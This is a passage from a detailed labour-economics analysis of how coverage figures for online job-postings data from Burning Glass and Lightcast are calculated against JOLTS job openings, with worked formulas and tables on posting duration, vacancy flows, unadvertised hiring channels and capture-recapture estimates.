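Even with a perfect ratio, active postings are not comparable with JOLTS openings, because active postings still include jobs that employers advertised and filled within the month. Carnevale and colleagues divided one count by the other, although they warned that this difference could make the two sources diverge substantially.

The employer who posts one advertisement a day has 50 advertisements active during the month, but only 20 live on the last day. If each advertisement stands for one opening, JOLTS counts 20 openings, all advertised online. The true coverage is therefore 100 per cent, but dividing active postings by openings gives 250 per cent.

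Carnevale and colleagues did not convert their estimate into a month-end count, but their figures are enough to do so. Subtracting the new postings from the active ones leaves those carried over from the month before:

carried over = new ÷ r − new = new × (1 − r) ÷ r

These postings were already live when the month began. If as many postings close each month as open, the same number are live when it ends. The month-end stock for June 2013 is then 1.6 million × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 1.07 million postings, which is 27 per cent of JOLTS openings rather than 70 per cent.

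The table gives both versions of the calculation for different ratios. All percentages are of 3.9 million openings.

| Ratio | Average time online | Active postings | Share of JOLTS | Month-end stock | Share of JOLTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 13 days | 2.29 million | 59% | 0.69 million | 18% |
| 0.60 | 20 days | 2.67 million | 68% | 1.07 million | 27% |
| 0.50 | 30 days | 3.20 million | 82% | 1.60 million | 41% |
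| 0.49 | 32 days | 3.27 million | 84% | 1.67 million | 43% |

The month-end stock is the right quantity to compare with JOLTS, but it is more sensitive to the ratio than active postings are. Lowering the ratio from 0.7 to 0.5 raises active postings by 40 per cent and more than doubles the month-end stock. This is because active postings include every new posting, however briefly it stays up, whereas the month-end stock is proportional to the average time online.

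The conversion is valid only if HWOL's total covers a whole month, and the Conference Board confirms in its technical notes that it does. The October total, for example, is the sum of all advertisements posted from 14 September to 13 October. It includes an advertisement posted on 20 September and removed a week later.

This also helps to explain why HWOL had 28 per cent more advertisements than JOLTS had openings, a difference that Carnevale and colleagues mention in a footnote. If 60 per cent of HWOL's 4.98 million advertisements in June 2013 were new, only about 2 million were carried over, equal to 51 per cent of JOLTS openings. If 49 per cent were new, the figure is 65 per cent. Remaining duplicates and advertisements with no job behind them may also have inflated HWOL's count, but the excess over JOLTS could have arisen without them.

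The steady-state assumption is a good one for June 2013, when HWOL's total rose by only about 1 per cent. Over the first half of the year, the total rose by an average of 800 advertisements a month. In a month when postings were growing by 10 per cent, the month-end stock would be about 10 per cent larger than the formula gives, and at the start of a recession it would be smaller than the formula gives.

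Reposting is a more serious problem. HWOL's total includes advertisements "reposted from the previous month". If an employer took an advertisement down in one period and put it back up in the next, it would add to the number carried over even if it was not live on the day between the two periods. The formula would then overestimate the stock.

An error in the other direction arises because employers often take an advertisement down once they have enough applicants, while JOLTS counts the job as open until someone accepts an offer. If every employer advertised online but took the advertisement down halfway through its search, the month-end stock of postings would be about half the number of openings. The share of openings that employers advertised online at some point could therefore be considerably higher than 27 per cent.

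### Recording when each posting ends

Lightcast records a start and an end date for each posting, so it no longer needs a ratio from another source to convert new postings into active ones. But its published counts of active postings include postings that closed before the last day of the month, so dividing them by JOLTS openings would repeat the mismatch. A researcher with the dates can instead count the postings that were live on the last business day, without assuming a steady state.

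An example from an earlier version of Lightcast's methodology shows how much the count depends on the method. One posting combines two advertisements, the first running from 1 January to 2 March 2022 and the second from 2 March to 1 May. It counts as a new posting only in January, but it is active in five calendar months and live on the last business day of four. If the employer hired someone on 20 February and never removed the second advertisement, JOLTS would count the job once, at the end of January.

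The accuracy of this approach therefore depends on the recorded end dates, many of which Lightcast assigns according to the posting's age. Errors in those dates affect the month-end stock more than they affect active postings. Lightcast expected better detection of expired advertisements to lower active postings by about 15 per cent and leave new postings unchanged, so the whole reduction would have come from postings carried over. If the ratio of new to active postings is 0.6, a 15 per cent fall in active postings means a 37.5 per cent fall in those carried over. For Lightcast's recent data, this is still the best way to match JOLTS, provided the researcher knows which version of the expiry rules produced the dates.

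### Turning JOLTS into a flow

A researcher can also compare new postings with an estimate of how many vacancies opened during the month, rather than estimating how many postings were live at the end of it. JOLTS does not collect the number of new vacancies, but Davis and colleagues showed how to infer it from hires and month-end vacancies.

Their model describes what happens on each working day. Employers fill a fraction f of the vacancies they had the day before. A much smaller fraction, δ, lapse because employers give up on them, and θ new vacancies open:

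hires today = f × vacancies yesterday

vacancies today = (1 − f) × (1 − δ) × vacancies yesterday + θ

JOLTS reports only monthly figures, so the next step is to add up the days. Davis and colleagues use 26 working days a month. Let k stand for (1 − f) × (1 − δ), the fraction of vacancies that survive a day, and let V₀ and V₁ be the vacancies at the end of the previous month and of the current one. Hires over the month are H. Then

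V₁ = k²⁶ V₀ + θ × (1 + k + k² + … + k²⁵)

H = f V₀ × (1 + k + k² + … + k²⁵) + f θ × (25 + 24k + 23k² + … + k²⁴)

The first equation splits month-end vacancies into those that survived from the previous month and those that opened in the current one. The second splits hires the same way. JOLTS supplies V₀, V₁ and H. Davis and colleagues assume that δ, the rate at which vacancies lapse, equals the layoff rate. This assumption hardly affects the results because f is so much larger. The two remaining unknowns are f and θ, and a computer can solve for them by trial and error.

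For June 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2013) gives revised figures of 3.869 million openings and 4.318 million hires. Haver Analytics' *U.S. JOLTS Job Openings Rate Dips in July* (2013) gives the starting stock of 3.907 million openings at the end of May and the monthly layoff rate of 1.2 per cent. Dividing the layoff rate by 26 gives a δ of about 0.0005 a day. The equations then give f = 0.0427 and θ = 166,300, which means that each working day employers filled about 4.3 per cent of their vacancies and opened 166,300 new ones. At that filling rate, the average vacancy lasted 23 working days.

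Over 26 days that makes 4.32 million new vacancies. Adding these to the initial 3.907 million and subtracting 4.318 million hires and about 45,000 lapsed vacancies leaves the 3.869 million that JOLTS reported for the end of June. About 1.24 million of those had already been open at the end of May.

A simpler version, which Davis and colleagues mention in a footnote, treats the stock of vacancies as constant. The daily fill rate is then hires divided by vacancies and by 26, or 4.3 per cent, and the number of new vacancies is 4.36 million. The two versions differ by less than 1 per cent here. Davis and colleagues found that the simpler one generally works well for national totals but can be far off for individual industries or groups of employers.

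Burning Glass's 1.6 million new postings amount to 37 per cent of the 4.32 million new vacancies. This compares one flow with another and doesn't use HWOL's ratio. The month-end comparison gives a lower figure, 27 per cent, because a ratio of 0.6 implies that postings stay up for about 17 working days, six fewer than the average vacancy. If postings lasted as long as vacancies, the ratio would be 0.53 and both comparisons would give 37 per cent. HWOL's ratios for early 2013 and early 2014, between 0.49 and 0.52, are closer to 0.53 than to the 0.6 in the original calculation.

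The model probably overstates the number of new vacancies, because it assumes that every hire fills one. Some employers hire a good candidate without having had an opening. An earlier version of the paper, also called *The establishment-level behavior of vacancies and hiring*, estimated that more than one hire in six happens without a vacancy as JOLTS defines it. Removing a sixth of June's hires lowers the estimate of new vacancies to about 3.6 million and raises Burning Glass's share to 44 per cent.

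Advertisement duration still has some effect on the flow comparison. An employer who spends five months looking for a specialist opens one vacancy, but Burning Glass can count the reposted advertisements as three new postings under its 60-day rule. For jobs where searches take that long, new postings could outnumber new vacancies even if some employers never advertised online.

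## What the published coverage figures of 70, 85 and 99 per cent measure

Published estimates of how much US labour demand the Burning Glass data cover rose from 60–70 per cent in 2014 to 99 per cent in 2025. As far as the descriptions show, each estimate is a count of postings divided by the number of JOLTS openings. This ratio can rise because employers advertise more of their jobs online or because the company changes how it counts postings.

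### Who calculated each figure

The 70 per cent figure is the only one that people outside Burning Glass calculated and that a reader can reproduce. Carnevale and colleagues, using data that Burning Glass gave them, published every number behind their estimate of roughly 70 per cent for June 2013, but not the monthly figures behind their general range of 60 to 70 per cent. They called the calculation "back-of-the-envelope".

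In one passage they estimate that the active postings Burning Glass captured each month equal 60 to 70 per cent of openings, but in the abstract they write that 60 to 70 per cent of openings "are now posted on the Internet". The second claim is stronger because it assumes that each posting represents one opening and that Burning Glass had found every advertisement online.

Burning Glass itself calculated the 85 per cent figure, in an undated brief on representativeness that uses data up to June 2018. The company states that it applied the same method, with the new-to-active ratio from HWOL, and that its postings came to "roughly 85%" of the jobs in JOLTS in 2016. It does not give the number of postings, the number of openings or the ratio, or explain whether the result is an average for the year.

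The most important omission is the ratio Burning Glass used to calculate the 85 per cent figure. If it used 0.6 again, its new postings in 2016 equalled 51 per cent of JOLTS openings (0.85 × 0.6), up from 41 per cent in June 2013. If it used 0.49, the ratio in the Conference Board's revised figures for February 2013 and January 2014, they equalled 42 per cent, almost the same as in June 2013. The rise from 70 to 85 per cent could therefore reflect a real gain in coverage or no gain.

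The 85 per cent figure reached a wider audience through the AI Index, an annual report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). An appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) repeats the brief's explanation almost word for word, including "roughly 85%" for 2016, but then gives the data's coverage as "over 85% of the total labor demand". This turns an approximate figure for one year into an undated minimum, and the appendix contains no new calculation to support the change.

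Three Burning Glass employees, Bledi Taska, Layla O'Kane and Zhou Zhou, prepared that passage. It is the company's account of its own data, so an economist who cites both the brief and the AI Index has only one source for the figure.

According to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the company has contributed to the AI Index since 2021. The economy chapter of the 2025 edition, Kariuki's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), kept the passage but changed the figure to "over 99% of the total labor demand". It dropped the explanation of new and active postings, along with the mentions of HWOL and the year 2016. The only remaining description of the method is the phrase "Based on comparisons between JOLTS and Lightcast". The next sentence, about unadvertised jobs in small businesses and union hiring halls, is almost unchanged from 2021. Lightcast's staff again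 prepared the text.

The new 99 per cent figure probably comes from a benchmark in Lightcast's online help pages. Lightcast states there that since 2013 the jobs it captures each month have averaged 99.1 per cent of those in JOLTS. It doesn't give counts, yearly figures or an end date for the average, or say whether it compared JOLTS with new postings, active postings or the postings live at the end of each month.

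### Why there are two figures for 2013

Lightcast's 99 per cent average begins in 2013, when the HWOL ratio was about 70 per cent. Both figures could be correct, but only if very high ratios in later years offset the low ones at the start. If the average runs from 2013 to 2024 and the ratio rose evenly from 70 per cent in 2013 to 85 per cent in 2016, the remaining eight years would have to average about 110 per cent.

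No dataset can contain 110 per cent of all job openings. Either Lightcast's figures for the early years are now much higher than those published at the time, or its ratio has often exceeded 100 per cent.

One possible cause is that Burning Glass expanded its search from about 15,000 websites in 2014 to more than 45,000 by the time of its brief. Carnevale and colleagues found that the largest 1,000 sites supplied nearly 95 per cent of advertisements, so the other 14,000 supplied about 5 per cent. If the 30,000 additional sites supplied as many advertisements per site as those 14,000, they would increase the total collected by about 11 per cent. That would raise a ratio of 70 per cent to about 78 per cent, or less if many of the added advertisements were copies.

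The number of sites is also an unreliable guide. Kariuki gives 51,000 for Lightcast, while *Complement or Substitute?* (2024), a study of how AI affects demand for human skills, gives more than 65,000 for postings from 2018 to 2023. Lightcast's own methodology gives more than 220,000, including past sources. A spider that starts visiting a site today cannot collect its advertisements from 2013. The company would have needed someone else's archive, which it may have acquired when it merged with Emsi. Added sources could explain some of the growth after 2013, but they are a weak explanation for a higher figure in 2013 itself.

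Lightcast regularly reprocesses its whole collection, so it may also have revised the 2013 data. With a new-to-active ratio of 0.6, a coverage ratio of 99.1 per cent in June 2013 would require 2.3 million new postings instead of 1.6 million, an increase of 45 per cent. Lightcast's documented US revisions changed new postings by about 5 per cent at most, and better deduplication would have lowered the count.

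The most likely cause is a different definition of an active posting. Lightcast now assigns an end date to each posting and no longer needs HWOL's ratio of new to active postings. If Lightcast still has 1.6 million new postings for June 2013, a coverage ratio of 99.1 per cent implies 3.86 million active postings and a new-to-active ratio of 0.41. The Burning Glass counts for Indiana in August 2018 give almost the same ratio, 0.39. Replacing HWOL's ratio with the company's own could therefore raise the 2013 coverage estimate from 70 to 99 per cent without any additional advertisements.

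The higher estimate would not necessarily be better. A ratio of 0.41 implies that the average posting stays active for about six weeks, whereas the average vacancy in June 2013 lasted 23 working days, or less than a month. Some of the extra active postings would probably be for jobs that employers had already filled. The count would also include postings that closed before the end of the month. Removing the 1.6 million that close in a steady month leaves 2.26 million, or 58 per cent of JOLTS openings.

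A Lightcast subscriber could test these explanations by downloading the counts for June 2013. If the number of new postings is still close to 1.6 million, added sources and reprocessing explain little of the difference. If the number of active postings is close to 3.9 million, the definition explains most of it. To test the effect of new sources in later years, the subscriber would also need to count only postings from sites the company has searched throughout the period.

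The 2016 figure is harder to check because Lightcast has reprocessed those postings many times since the brief. A researcher would need a copy of the data made around that time, as well as HWOL's counts for 2016.

### Why the ratio is not the share of openings advertised

Even a coverage ratio with full documentation would not show what share of openings employers advertise online. The ratio depends on three quantities:

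- s is the share of openings that employers advertise online and the company captures.
- a is the average number of postings for each of those openings.
- g is the share of all postings that have no opening behind them.

If employers have O openings, the company captures advertisements for s × O of them, and these produce s × a × O postings. Those postings make up a fraction 1 − g of the dataset, because the rest have no opening behind them. The total number of postings is therefore s × a × O ÷ (1 − g), and dividing by O gives

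coverage ratio = s × a ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose employers have 100 openings, and the company captures one posting each for 70 of them plus 15 ghost advertisements. Its 85 postings give a coverage ratio of 85 per cent, although 30 openings are missing. In the formula, s is 0.70, a is 1 and g is about 0.18. This value of g is hypothetical but close to Greenhouse's estimate of 19 per cent for ghost jobs on job boards.

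The table gives more hypothetical cases.

| Share of openings captured (s) | Postings per captured opening (a) | Share of postings with no opening (g) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 85% |
| 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.18 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 99% |

In the first three rows the company captures the same 70 per cent of openings, but the ratio matches a different published figure in each. Getting from the second row to the third only takes a second posting for about one captured opening in six, for example because an agency also advertised the job. In the fourth row, some employers fill several jobs from one advertisement, which lowers a and partly offsets the effect of the ghost advertisements.

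Rearranging the formula gives s = coverage ratio × (1 − g) ÷ a. If g is between 0 and 0.2 and a is between 0.8 and 1.2, a coverage ratio of 99 per cent is consistent with capturing between 66 per cent and all of openings. For a ratio of 85 per cent, the range is 57 per cent to all. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the higher ratio is weak evidence of better coverage.

Unlike a share, the coverage ratio can exceed 100 per cent. HWOL once had 28 per cent more advertisements than JOLTS had openings, a ratio of 128 per cent. That figure clearly cannot be a share of openings, but a ratio of 99 per cent may contain the same errors. Lightcast's figure is an average of monthly ratios, some of which were probably above 100 per cent. If none were, a single month at 90 per cent would need ten months at exactly 100 per cent to bring the average back to 99.1, and the published postings counts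 have not been nearly that stable.

The examples in the table assume that both counts refer to the same day. In a monthly count of active postings, postings that close before the last day also belong in g, because JOLTS counts no opening for them. With a new-to-active ratio of 0.6 and steady numbers, 60 per cent of active postings close before the month ends, so g is at least 0.6 even without ghost advertisements. For June 2013, the unrounded coverage ratio of 68 per cent then implies that s × a was about 0.27, which matches the month-end comparison. The 0.27 excludes openings whose advertisements employers had already taken down.

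To measure s directly, a researcher would have to ask a sample of employers for their current openings and look for each one in the postings data. Carnevale and colleagues did not do this, and neither Burning Glass nor Lightcast reports having done it for its figure.

### Postings, openings and labour demand

JOLTS counts the unfilled jobs that employers report, whether or not they have advertised them. Burning Glass adds to the confusion by calling the survey "a direct count of Job Postings" in its brief. If JOLTS did count online postings, a ratio of 85 per cent would mean that Burning Glass had failed to find some of them. The company instead attributes the gap to jobs that employers never posted online, such as a restaurant job advertised by a sign in the window, an explanation that makes sense only if JOLTS counts openings.

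The description of JOLTS became less accurate in the AI Index. In the brief, Burning Glass described JOLTS as the main source of government data on job openings. In the 2021 AI Index appendix, Burning Glass staff changed this to data on "U.S. job postings", and the 2025 edition uses the same wording.

JOLTS counts the jobs open at a given time, so a job that stays open for several months appears in each month's figure. Lightcast objects in its help pages that this produces "an inflated job postings count", but the job would be counted more than once only if someone added the months together.

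Reading the coverage figures as shares of total labour demand is a larger error. Total labour demand includes filled jobs as well as openings, and openings are less than 5 per cent of it, so even a dataset with 99 per cent of openings would cover less than 5 per cent of total labour demand.

These passages may have been meant to describe demand for new workers, but 99 per cent is still implausible as a share of openings. Employers had 7.27 million openings in July 2026, so at 99.1 per cent coverage Lightcast would have missed only about 65,000. Construction and accommodation and food services together had almost a million openings that month, and Lightcast names construction and food preparation among the areas where employers often do not advertise online. If employers in these two industries had not advertised one opening in ten online, Lightcast would have missed about 100,000 openings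 there alone.

Other users of the data make a narrower claim, which covers only online vacancies. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes Lightcast's figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), warns that the data leave out jobs that employers do not advertise online. *Complement or Substitute?* describes the data as the "near-universe" of online vacancies. That description could be true even if employers advertised only half of their openings online, and checking it would require comparing the data with other collections of advertisements rather than with JOLTS.

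## Jobs that are filled without an online advertisement

Burning Glass attributes the openings missing from its data to small businesses and union hiring halls, but its brief gives no figures for either. These jobs can explain why postings fall short of JOLTS openings only if JOLTS counts them. A job that neither source counts, such as one open only to former employees, does not affect the gap.

| How the employer recruits | JOLTS opening | Posting |
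|---|---|---|
| Sign in the window or word of mouth | Yes, if still open on the last business day | No |
| Request to a union hiring hall | Probably, if still open on the last business day | Usually no |
| Recall of former employees only | No | Usually no |
| Promotion or transfer only | No | Usually no |
| Hiring a good candidate without having had an opening | No | No |
| One permanent advertisement for many jobs | Yes, for each specific position still open | Yes, but fewer postings than jobs |

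### Small employers

In October 2026, establishments with fewer than 50 employees had 3.58 million of the 6.88 million private-sector openings, or 52 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings, hires, and separations levels and rates by establishment size class*. This figure overstates small businesses' share of openings, because an eight-employee coffee shop counts as small even if it belongs to a national chain that advertises every job on its website.

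The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also grouped establishments by the size of the firm that owns them. In 2017, firms with fewer than 50 employees had 28 per cent of private-sector employment, and firms with 500 or more had 47 per cent. The large firms had the highest openings rate, so the small firms' share of openings was probably no more than 28 per cent.

Burning Glass's coverage figure for 2016 is 85 per cent, so 15 per cent of openings are missing from its data. If small firms had 28 per cent of all openings, they would account for the whole gap only if they kept more than half of theirs offline. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than the one in the brief. At Lightcast's later coverage figure of 99.1 per cent, small firms would be advertising about 97 per cent of their openings online even if every missing opening were theirs.

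The figures for the smallest employers are also volatile. HRD's *Small businesses are hiring aggressively. Most aren't ready for it* (2026) reported that openings at establishments with fewer than ten employees rose by 625,000 in April 2026, out of a national rise of 731,000. These establishments accounted for 17 per cent of private openings in October 2025 and 21 per cent a year later.

Small establishments account for a larger share of hires than of openings. The table is based on a 2012 draft by Davis and colleagues, who used JOLTS records from 2001 to 2006. The shares of openings and hires include government and are calculated from the rates and employment shares in the draft.

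| Employees at the establishment | Share of employment | Share of openings | Share of hires | Hires per opening | Average vacancy (working days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 12% | 9% | 12% | 1.6 | 16.5 |
| 10 to 49 | 23% | 21% | 27% | 1.7 | 15.2 |
| 50 to 249 | 28% | 29% | 33% | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| 250 to 999 | 17% | 19% | 16% | 1.1 | 24.1 |
| 1,000 to 4,999 | 13% | 15% | 8% | 0.7 | 37.9 |
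| 5,000 or more | 6% | 6% | 3% | 0.7 | 38.9 |

Establishments with fewer than 50 employees had about 30 per cent of openings but nearly 40 per cent of hires. They fill jobs quickly, so fewer of their vacancies are still open at the end of the month. If their jobs are not advertised online, postings data miss a larger share of hiring than a comparison with JOLTS openings would suggest.

The best evidence that small employers advertise less online comes from Denmark and Poland. Bagger and Galenianos, in *Vacancies and hiring through different recruiting channels*, linked Danish online advertisements to payroll records for 2003 to mid-2009. They linked no advertisements to 83 per cent of firms. These firms averaged 9.5 employees, compared with 48 at the others, and made 31 per cent of all hires. Some of them probably did advertise, because a third of the advertisements did not identify the firm.

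*Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater, 2021) compared the employers on Pracuj.pl, a large Polish job board, with the official vacancy survey. At the end of March 2018, the board had advertisements from 4,314 employers with 50 or more workers, equal to 59 per cent of the number with vacancies in the survey. For smaller employers, the figure was 3,741, or 8 per cent of the survey's number. The board charges a fee, so many small employers may have used free websites instead. Burning Glass is therefore probably right that small businesses advertise less of their hiring online, but neither study shows how many US openings this affects.

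### Union hiring halls

A union hiring hall keeps a list of available workers in a trade. A contractor with a union agreement calls the hall and asks for, say, four electricians. The hall offers the jobs to people on its list, often starting with those who have waited longest, and the contractor hires those who accept. When the work ends, they return to the list. Halls are common in unionised construction trades such as electrical work, pipefitting and ironwork, and they also supply workers to docks, ships and theatres.

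JOLTS would probably count the contractor's request as four openings. The positions exist, work could start within 30 days, and calling a hiring hall resembles contacting an employment agency, which counts as active recruiting in the survey. The exclusion for temporary agency workers does not apply because the contractor employs the electricians itself.

Openings filled through hiring halls would rarely last until the end of the month. Suppose a hall sends workers two working days after each request, and requests arrive evenly over a month of 26 working days. Of every 100 jobs filled this way, only about eight would be open on the last day, when JOLTS counts openings. The other 92 would appear in JOLTS as hires but never as openings, so they cannot explain why a postings count is lower than the JOLTS count. Davis and colleagues suggest that recruitment through halls may help explain why construction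 had 3.1 hires per opening, compared with 1.3 in the whole economy.

Union hiring halls are also too small to explain much of the gap. Construction had 4.5 per cent of JOLTS openings in July 2026. Even if builders had filled all of these openings through halls, they would account for less than a third of the 15 per cent that Burning Glass set out to explain. Roughly a million US construction employees, about a tenth of the total, are union members. If a tenth of the industry's openings were for union jobs, those would be less than half of one per cent of all openings. Halls for docks, ships and theatres would add a little more.

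These are limits on what union halls could contribute, because Burning Glass does not measure how many jobs the halls fill. The LMI Institute's *Understanding how to use job postings better in predicting hiring activity* lists union halls among the reasons construction jobs are missing from postings, alongside informal hiring, subcontracting and short assignments. It does not estimate how much each contributes.

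### Referrals, rehiring, promotion and standing recruitment

Bagger and Galenianos used Danish workers' employment histories to infer how firms found them. In 43 per cent of hires, the worker had worked for the same firm within the previous two years. In another 9 per cent, the worker had shared an earlier employer with one of the firm's current employees within about three years, which the researchers treated as a referral. The remaining 48 per cent had neither connection. When the researchers gave larger firms more weight, the referral share rose to 20 per cent, partly because their method finds few referrals at small firms.

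A job filled through a referral may also have been advertised, since an employee may see the advertisement and send it to a former colleague. Danish firms that advertised more also hired more people through these networks, so many employers probably use both methods. Beręsewicz and colleagues cite a survey in which 47 per cent of Polish companies used job boards in 2018 and 41 per cent used recommendations from their employees. These groups overlap, so 41 per cent is not the share of companies that avoided advertising. When an employer relies on word of mouth alone, JOLTS can count the opening, but data from online postings will not include it.

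Rehiring seems to replace advertising. Danish firms that advertised more tended to rehire fewer former workers, and Bagger and Galenianos suggest that firms try former workers first and advertise if they still need people. In the United States, Burning Glass and JOLTS would both miss a job that the employer offers only to workers it has laid off.

The Danish figure of 43 per cent may be much too high for the United States. The linked Danish firms hired 6.9 per cent of their workforce each month, twice the US rate in the JOLTS records. The figure also depends on how a hire is defined. *Vacancies, Employment Outcomes and Firm Growth* (Bagger, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020), a related study of Danish firms, treated workers who returned to the same employer within 92 days as if they had never left, which removes many rehires from the data.

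Burning Glass suggests that frequent promotion from within may explain why its data contain few education jobs. It is comparing postings with total employment, which includes people who were promoted into their jobs. Internal promotion does not explain a gap between postings and JOLTS, because JOLTS also excludes positions open only to internal candidates. A promotion often creates an opening at a lower level, and both sources can record that opening if the employer looks outside for a replacement.

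The brief also mentions "perpetually open positions" in construction. Suppose a builder hires three labourers a month from an advertisement that it renews all year. It makes 36 hires, but under Burning Glass's 60-day rule the advertisement would count as about six new postings. The number of postings therefore understates these jobs, even though they are advertised online.

### Hires at employers with no openings

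Using 577,268 monthly JOLTS reports, Davis and colleagues found that establishments that reported no openings at the end of one month made 41.6 per cent of all hires in the next.

The 41.6 per cent can include hires for jobs that were advertised online. For example, a café with no openings on 31 March can advertise online on 3 April and hire someone on 15 April. Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* nevertheless cites the figure as a sign that hiring depends heavily on passive recruiting and unconventional channels instead of postings.

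Davis and colleagues used their model of vacancy flows to estimate the share of hires that fill vacancies opened during the month by establishments with no openings at the end of the previous month. On average, employers filled about 5 per cent of their vacancies each working day. At that rate, about 44 per cent of a month's hires fill vacancies that opened during the same month. Establishments with no openings at the previous month's end had 45.1 per cent of employment. If they also created 45.1 per cent of new vacancies, hires into those vacancies would make up 0.44 × 0.451, or about 19.8 per cent, of all hires.

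This first estimate is too low because it assumes that every employer fills jobs at the same speed. The average vacancy lasted less than nine working days in the fifth of employment with the highest turnover and 88 in the fifth with the lowest. When Davis and colleagues repeated the calculation for smaller groups of similar establishments, the estimate rose to as much as 27.4 per cent of all hires.

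Vacancies that open and fill within the month therefore account for about two thirds of the 41.6 per cent. The remaining 14.2 per cent of all hires probably happened without a vacancy as JOLTS defines it. The employers may have recalled former workers, made temporary workers permanent or hired a good candidate who happened to apply. The estimate depends on the model, because JOLTS does not record how employers found each person.

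### Matching postings to individual employers

Dalton, Kahn and Mueller matched Burning Glass postings to individual US employers using the federal list of employers that pay unemployment insurance, then linked them to establishments' JOLTS reports. They report that postings rose steadily from 22 per cent of new openings in 2007 to 49 per cent in 2020 (abstract in the programme for the American Economic Association's *Hiring Difficulties, Recruitment Intensity, and the Dynamics of Vacancy*, 2023). A straight line between these figures gives about 34 per cent for 2013, close to the 37 per cent obtained earlier by comparing Burning Glass's June 2013 postings with new vacancies.

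These percentages compare one flow with another, which helps explain why they are much lower than the published coverage figures of 70 to 99 per cent. The researchers matched employers, not individual jobs, so the result for 2020 does not mean that 51 per cent of new openings went unadvertised.

Dalton, Kahn and Mueller also found that establishments with at least one posting in a month had about 2.5 new openings, and concluded that one posting represents several openings on average. An employer may instead advertise one job online and fill the others by word of mouth, and matching by employer cannot distinguish these cases. If each posting represented 2.5 openings, the postings would cover 55 per cent of new openings in 2007 but 122 per cent in 2020. Coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent, so either some postings in 2020 did not correspond to an opening or the average posting represented fewer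 than 2.5 openings that year.

The number also varied considerably between employers and rose sharply with an establishment's growth rate. Multiplying every employer's postings by 2.5 would therefore underestimate demand at fast-growing employers and overestimate it elsewhere.

The Danish data show how much hiring follows an advertisement. They come from Jobindex, a job board that searched the Danish web every day and merged copies of the same advertisement. Bagger and colleagues linked about two thirds of 1.9 million advertisements to a firm and found that advertising raised a firm's hiring rate by about half. Two thirds of the increase came in the same quarter as the advertisement and the rest in the next. The increase was larger at small firms, partly because one extra hire adds 10 per cent to a firm of ten people and 1 per cent to a firm of a hundred.

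Bagger and Galenianos instead estimated additional hires per advertisement. They found about 0.46 over the following months at firms with a typical amount of advertising, or 0.63 without rehires. The estimate varied little with firm size, whereas hires per JOLTS opening fall by more than half between the smallest and largest US establishments. The difference arises partly because the Danish estimate excludes hires that firms would have made without advertising, while the US ratio includes every hire.

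The Danish figure of about half a hire per advertisement is compatible with the US figure of 2.5 openings because the two estimates measure different things. The Danish estimate includes only the extra hiring associated with an advertisement, which may understate the number of jobs behind it, while the US estimate includes every new opening at an establishment that advertised, which may overstate it.

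### Estimating what neither source sees

Researchers can estimate how many employers are missing from two lists with a method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. If n₁ employers are on the first list, n₂ are on the second and m are on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one list has 200 employers, another has 150, and 50 are on both. The first list then includes a third of the employers on the second. If it also includes a third of all employers, the total is 600. The two lists together contain 300 different employers, so another 300 are on neither. The method assumes that being on one list makes an employer neither more nor less likely to be on the other.

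Beręsewicz and colleagues used this method to estimate how many employers in Poland had at least one vacancy. Their two lists were the job board Pracuj.pl and the register of jobs reported to public employment offices. In the first quarter of 2018, the register had 9,000 employers with fewer than 50 workers, the job board had 3,741, and only 100 were on both. The formula gives an estimate of 336,690 employers with vacancies, nearly half of all employers of that size in the country.

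That estimate is far too high because the overlap is small for another reason. Employers tend to use the public offices for low-paid jobs and the paid board for professionals, so those on one list are less likely to be on the other. The researchers therefore assumed that a share α of employers use exactly one of the two sources and that the rest choose each source independently. If p₁ is the chance of being on the register and p₂ is the chance that an independent employer is on the board, then

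share on both lists = (1 − α) × p₁ × p₂

This model has too many unknowns to solve from one set of counts, so the researchers split employers into those with fewer than 50 workers and those with more. They let p₂ differ between the groups, kept α and p₁ the same, and found the values that best fitted the observed counts. The table compares the results with the official survey.

| Quarter of 2018 | Official survey | Capture-recapture | Survey's shortfall |
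|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54,655 | 73,536 | 26% |
| Second | 56,076 | 63,364 | 12% |
| Third | 50,805 | 63,724 | 20% |
| Fourth | 44,108 | 49,147 | 10% |

The abstract gives the survey's undercount as 10 to 15 per cent and the conclusion gives it as 10 to 20 per cent, but the quarterly estimates range from 10 to 26 per cent. The confidence intervals for the two sources overlap in the second and fourth quarters. The survey also counts some branches separately from their parent companies, whereas the researchers combined them, so the two counts do not measure exactly the same thing.

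The result depends heavily on the assumption that small and large employers with vacancies are equally likely to be on the register. The model's estimate of that likelihood for the first quarter was 16.5 per cent. Dividing the 9,000 small employers on the register by 0.165 gives about 54,500, almost exactly the model's estimate of the number of small employers. If the survey's totals were right, the register would contain 19 per cent of small employers with vacancies and 43 per cent of large ones, so the assumption would be wrong and the model would overestimate the number of large employers.

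Some of the undercount is visible without the model. The survey estimated that 7,262 large employers had vacancies in the first quarter, while the two lists alone contained 6,898. If the survey's estimate were right, hardly any large employers could have recruited without using either source. In the second quarter, the survey estimated that employers had reported 34,132 vacancies to public employment offices, but the register contained 64,917. Some of the registered vacancies may have been out of date, although the offices regularly contact employers to check.

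The Polish undercount cannot be applied to JOLTS because it comes from a different survey and refers to employers, not jobs. A similar US study could start from the matched data that Dalton, Kahn and Mueller used, but its error might be in the opposite direction. Employers that advertise online may be more likely to report openings in JOLTS, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The method also cannot account for employers with no chance of being on either list, such as a builder that only rehires its former workers.

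## Differences by industry, occupation, education and region, and weights that correct them

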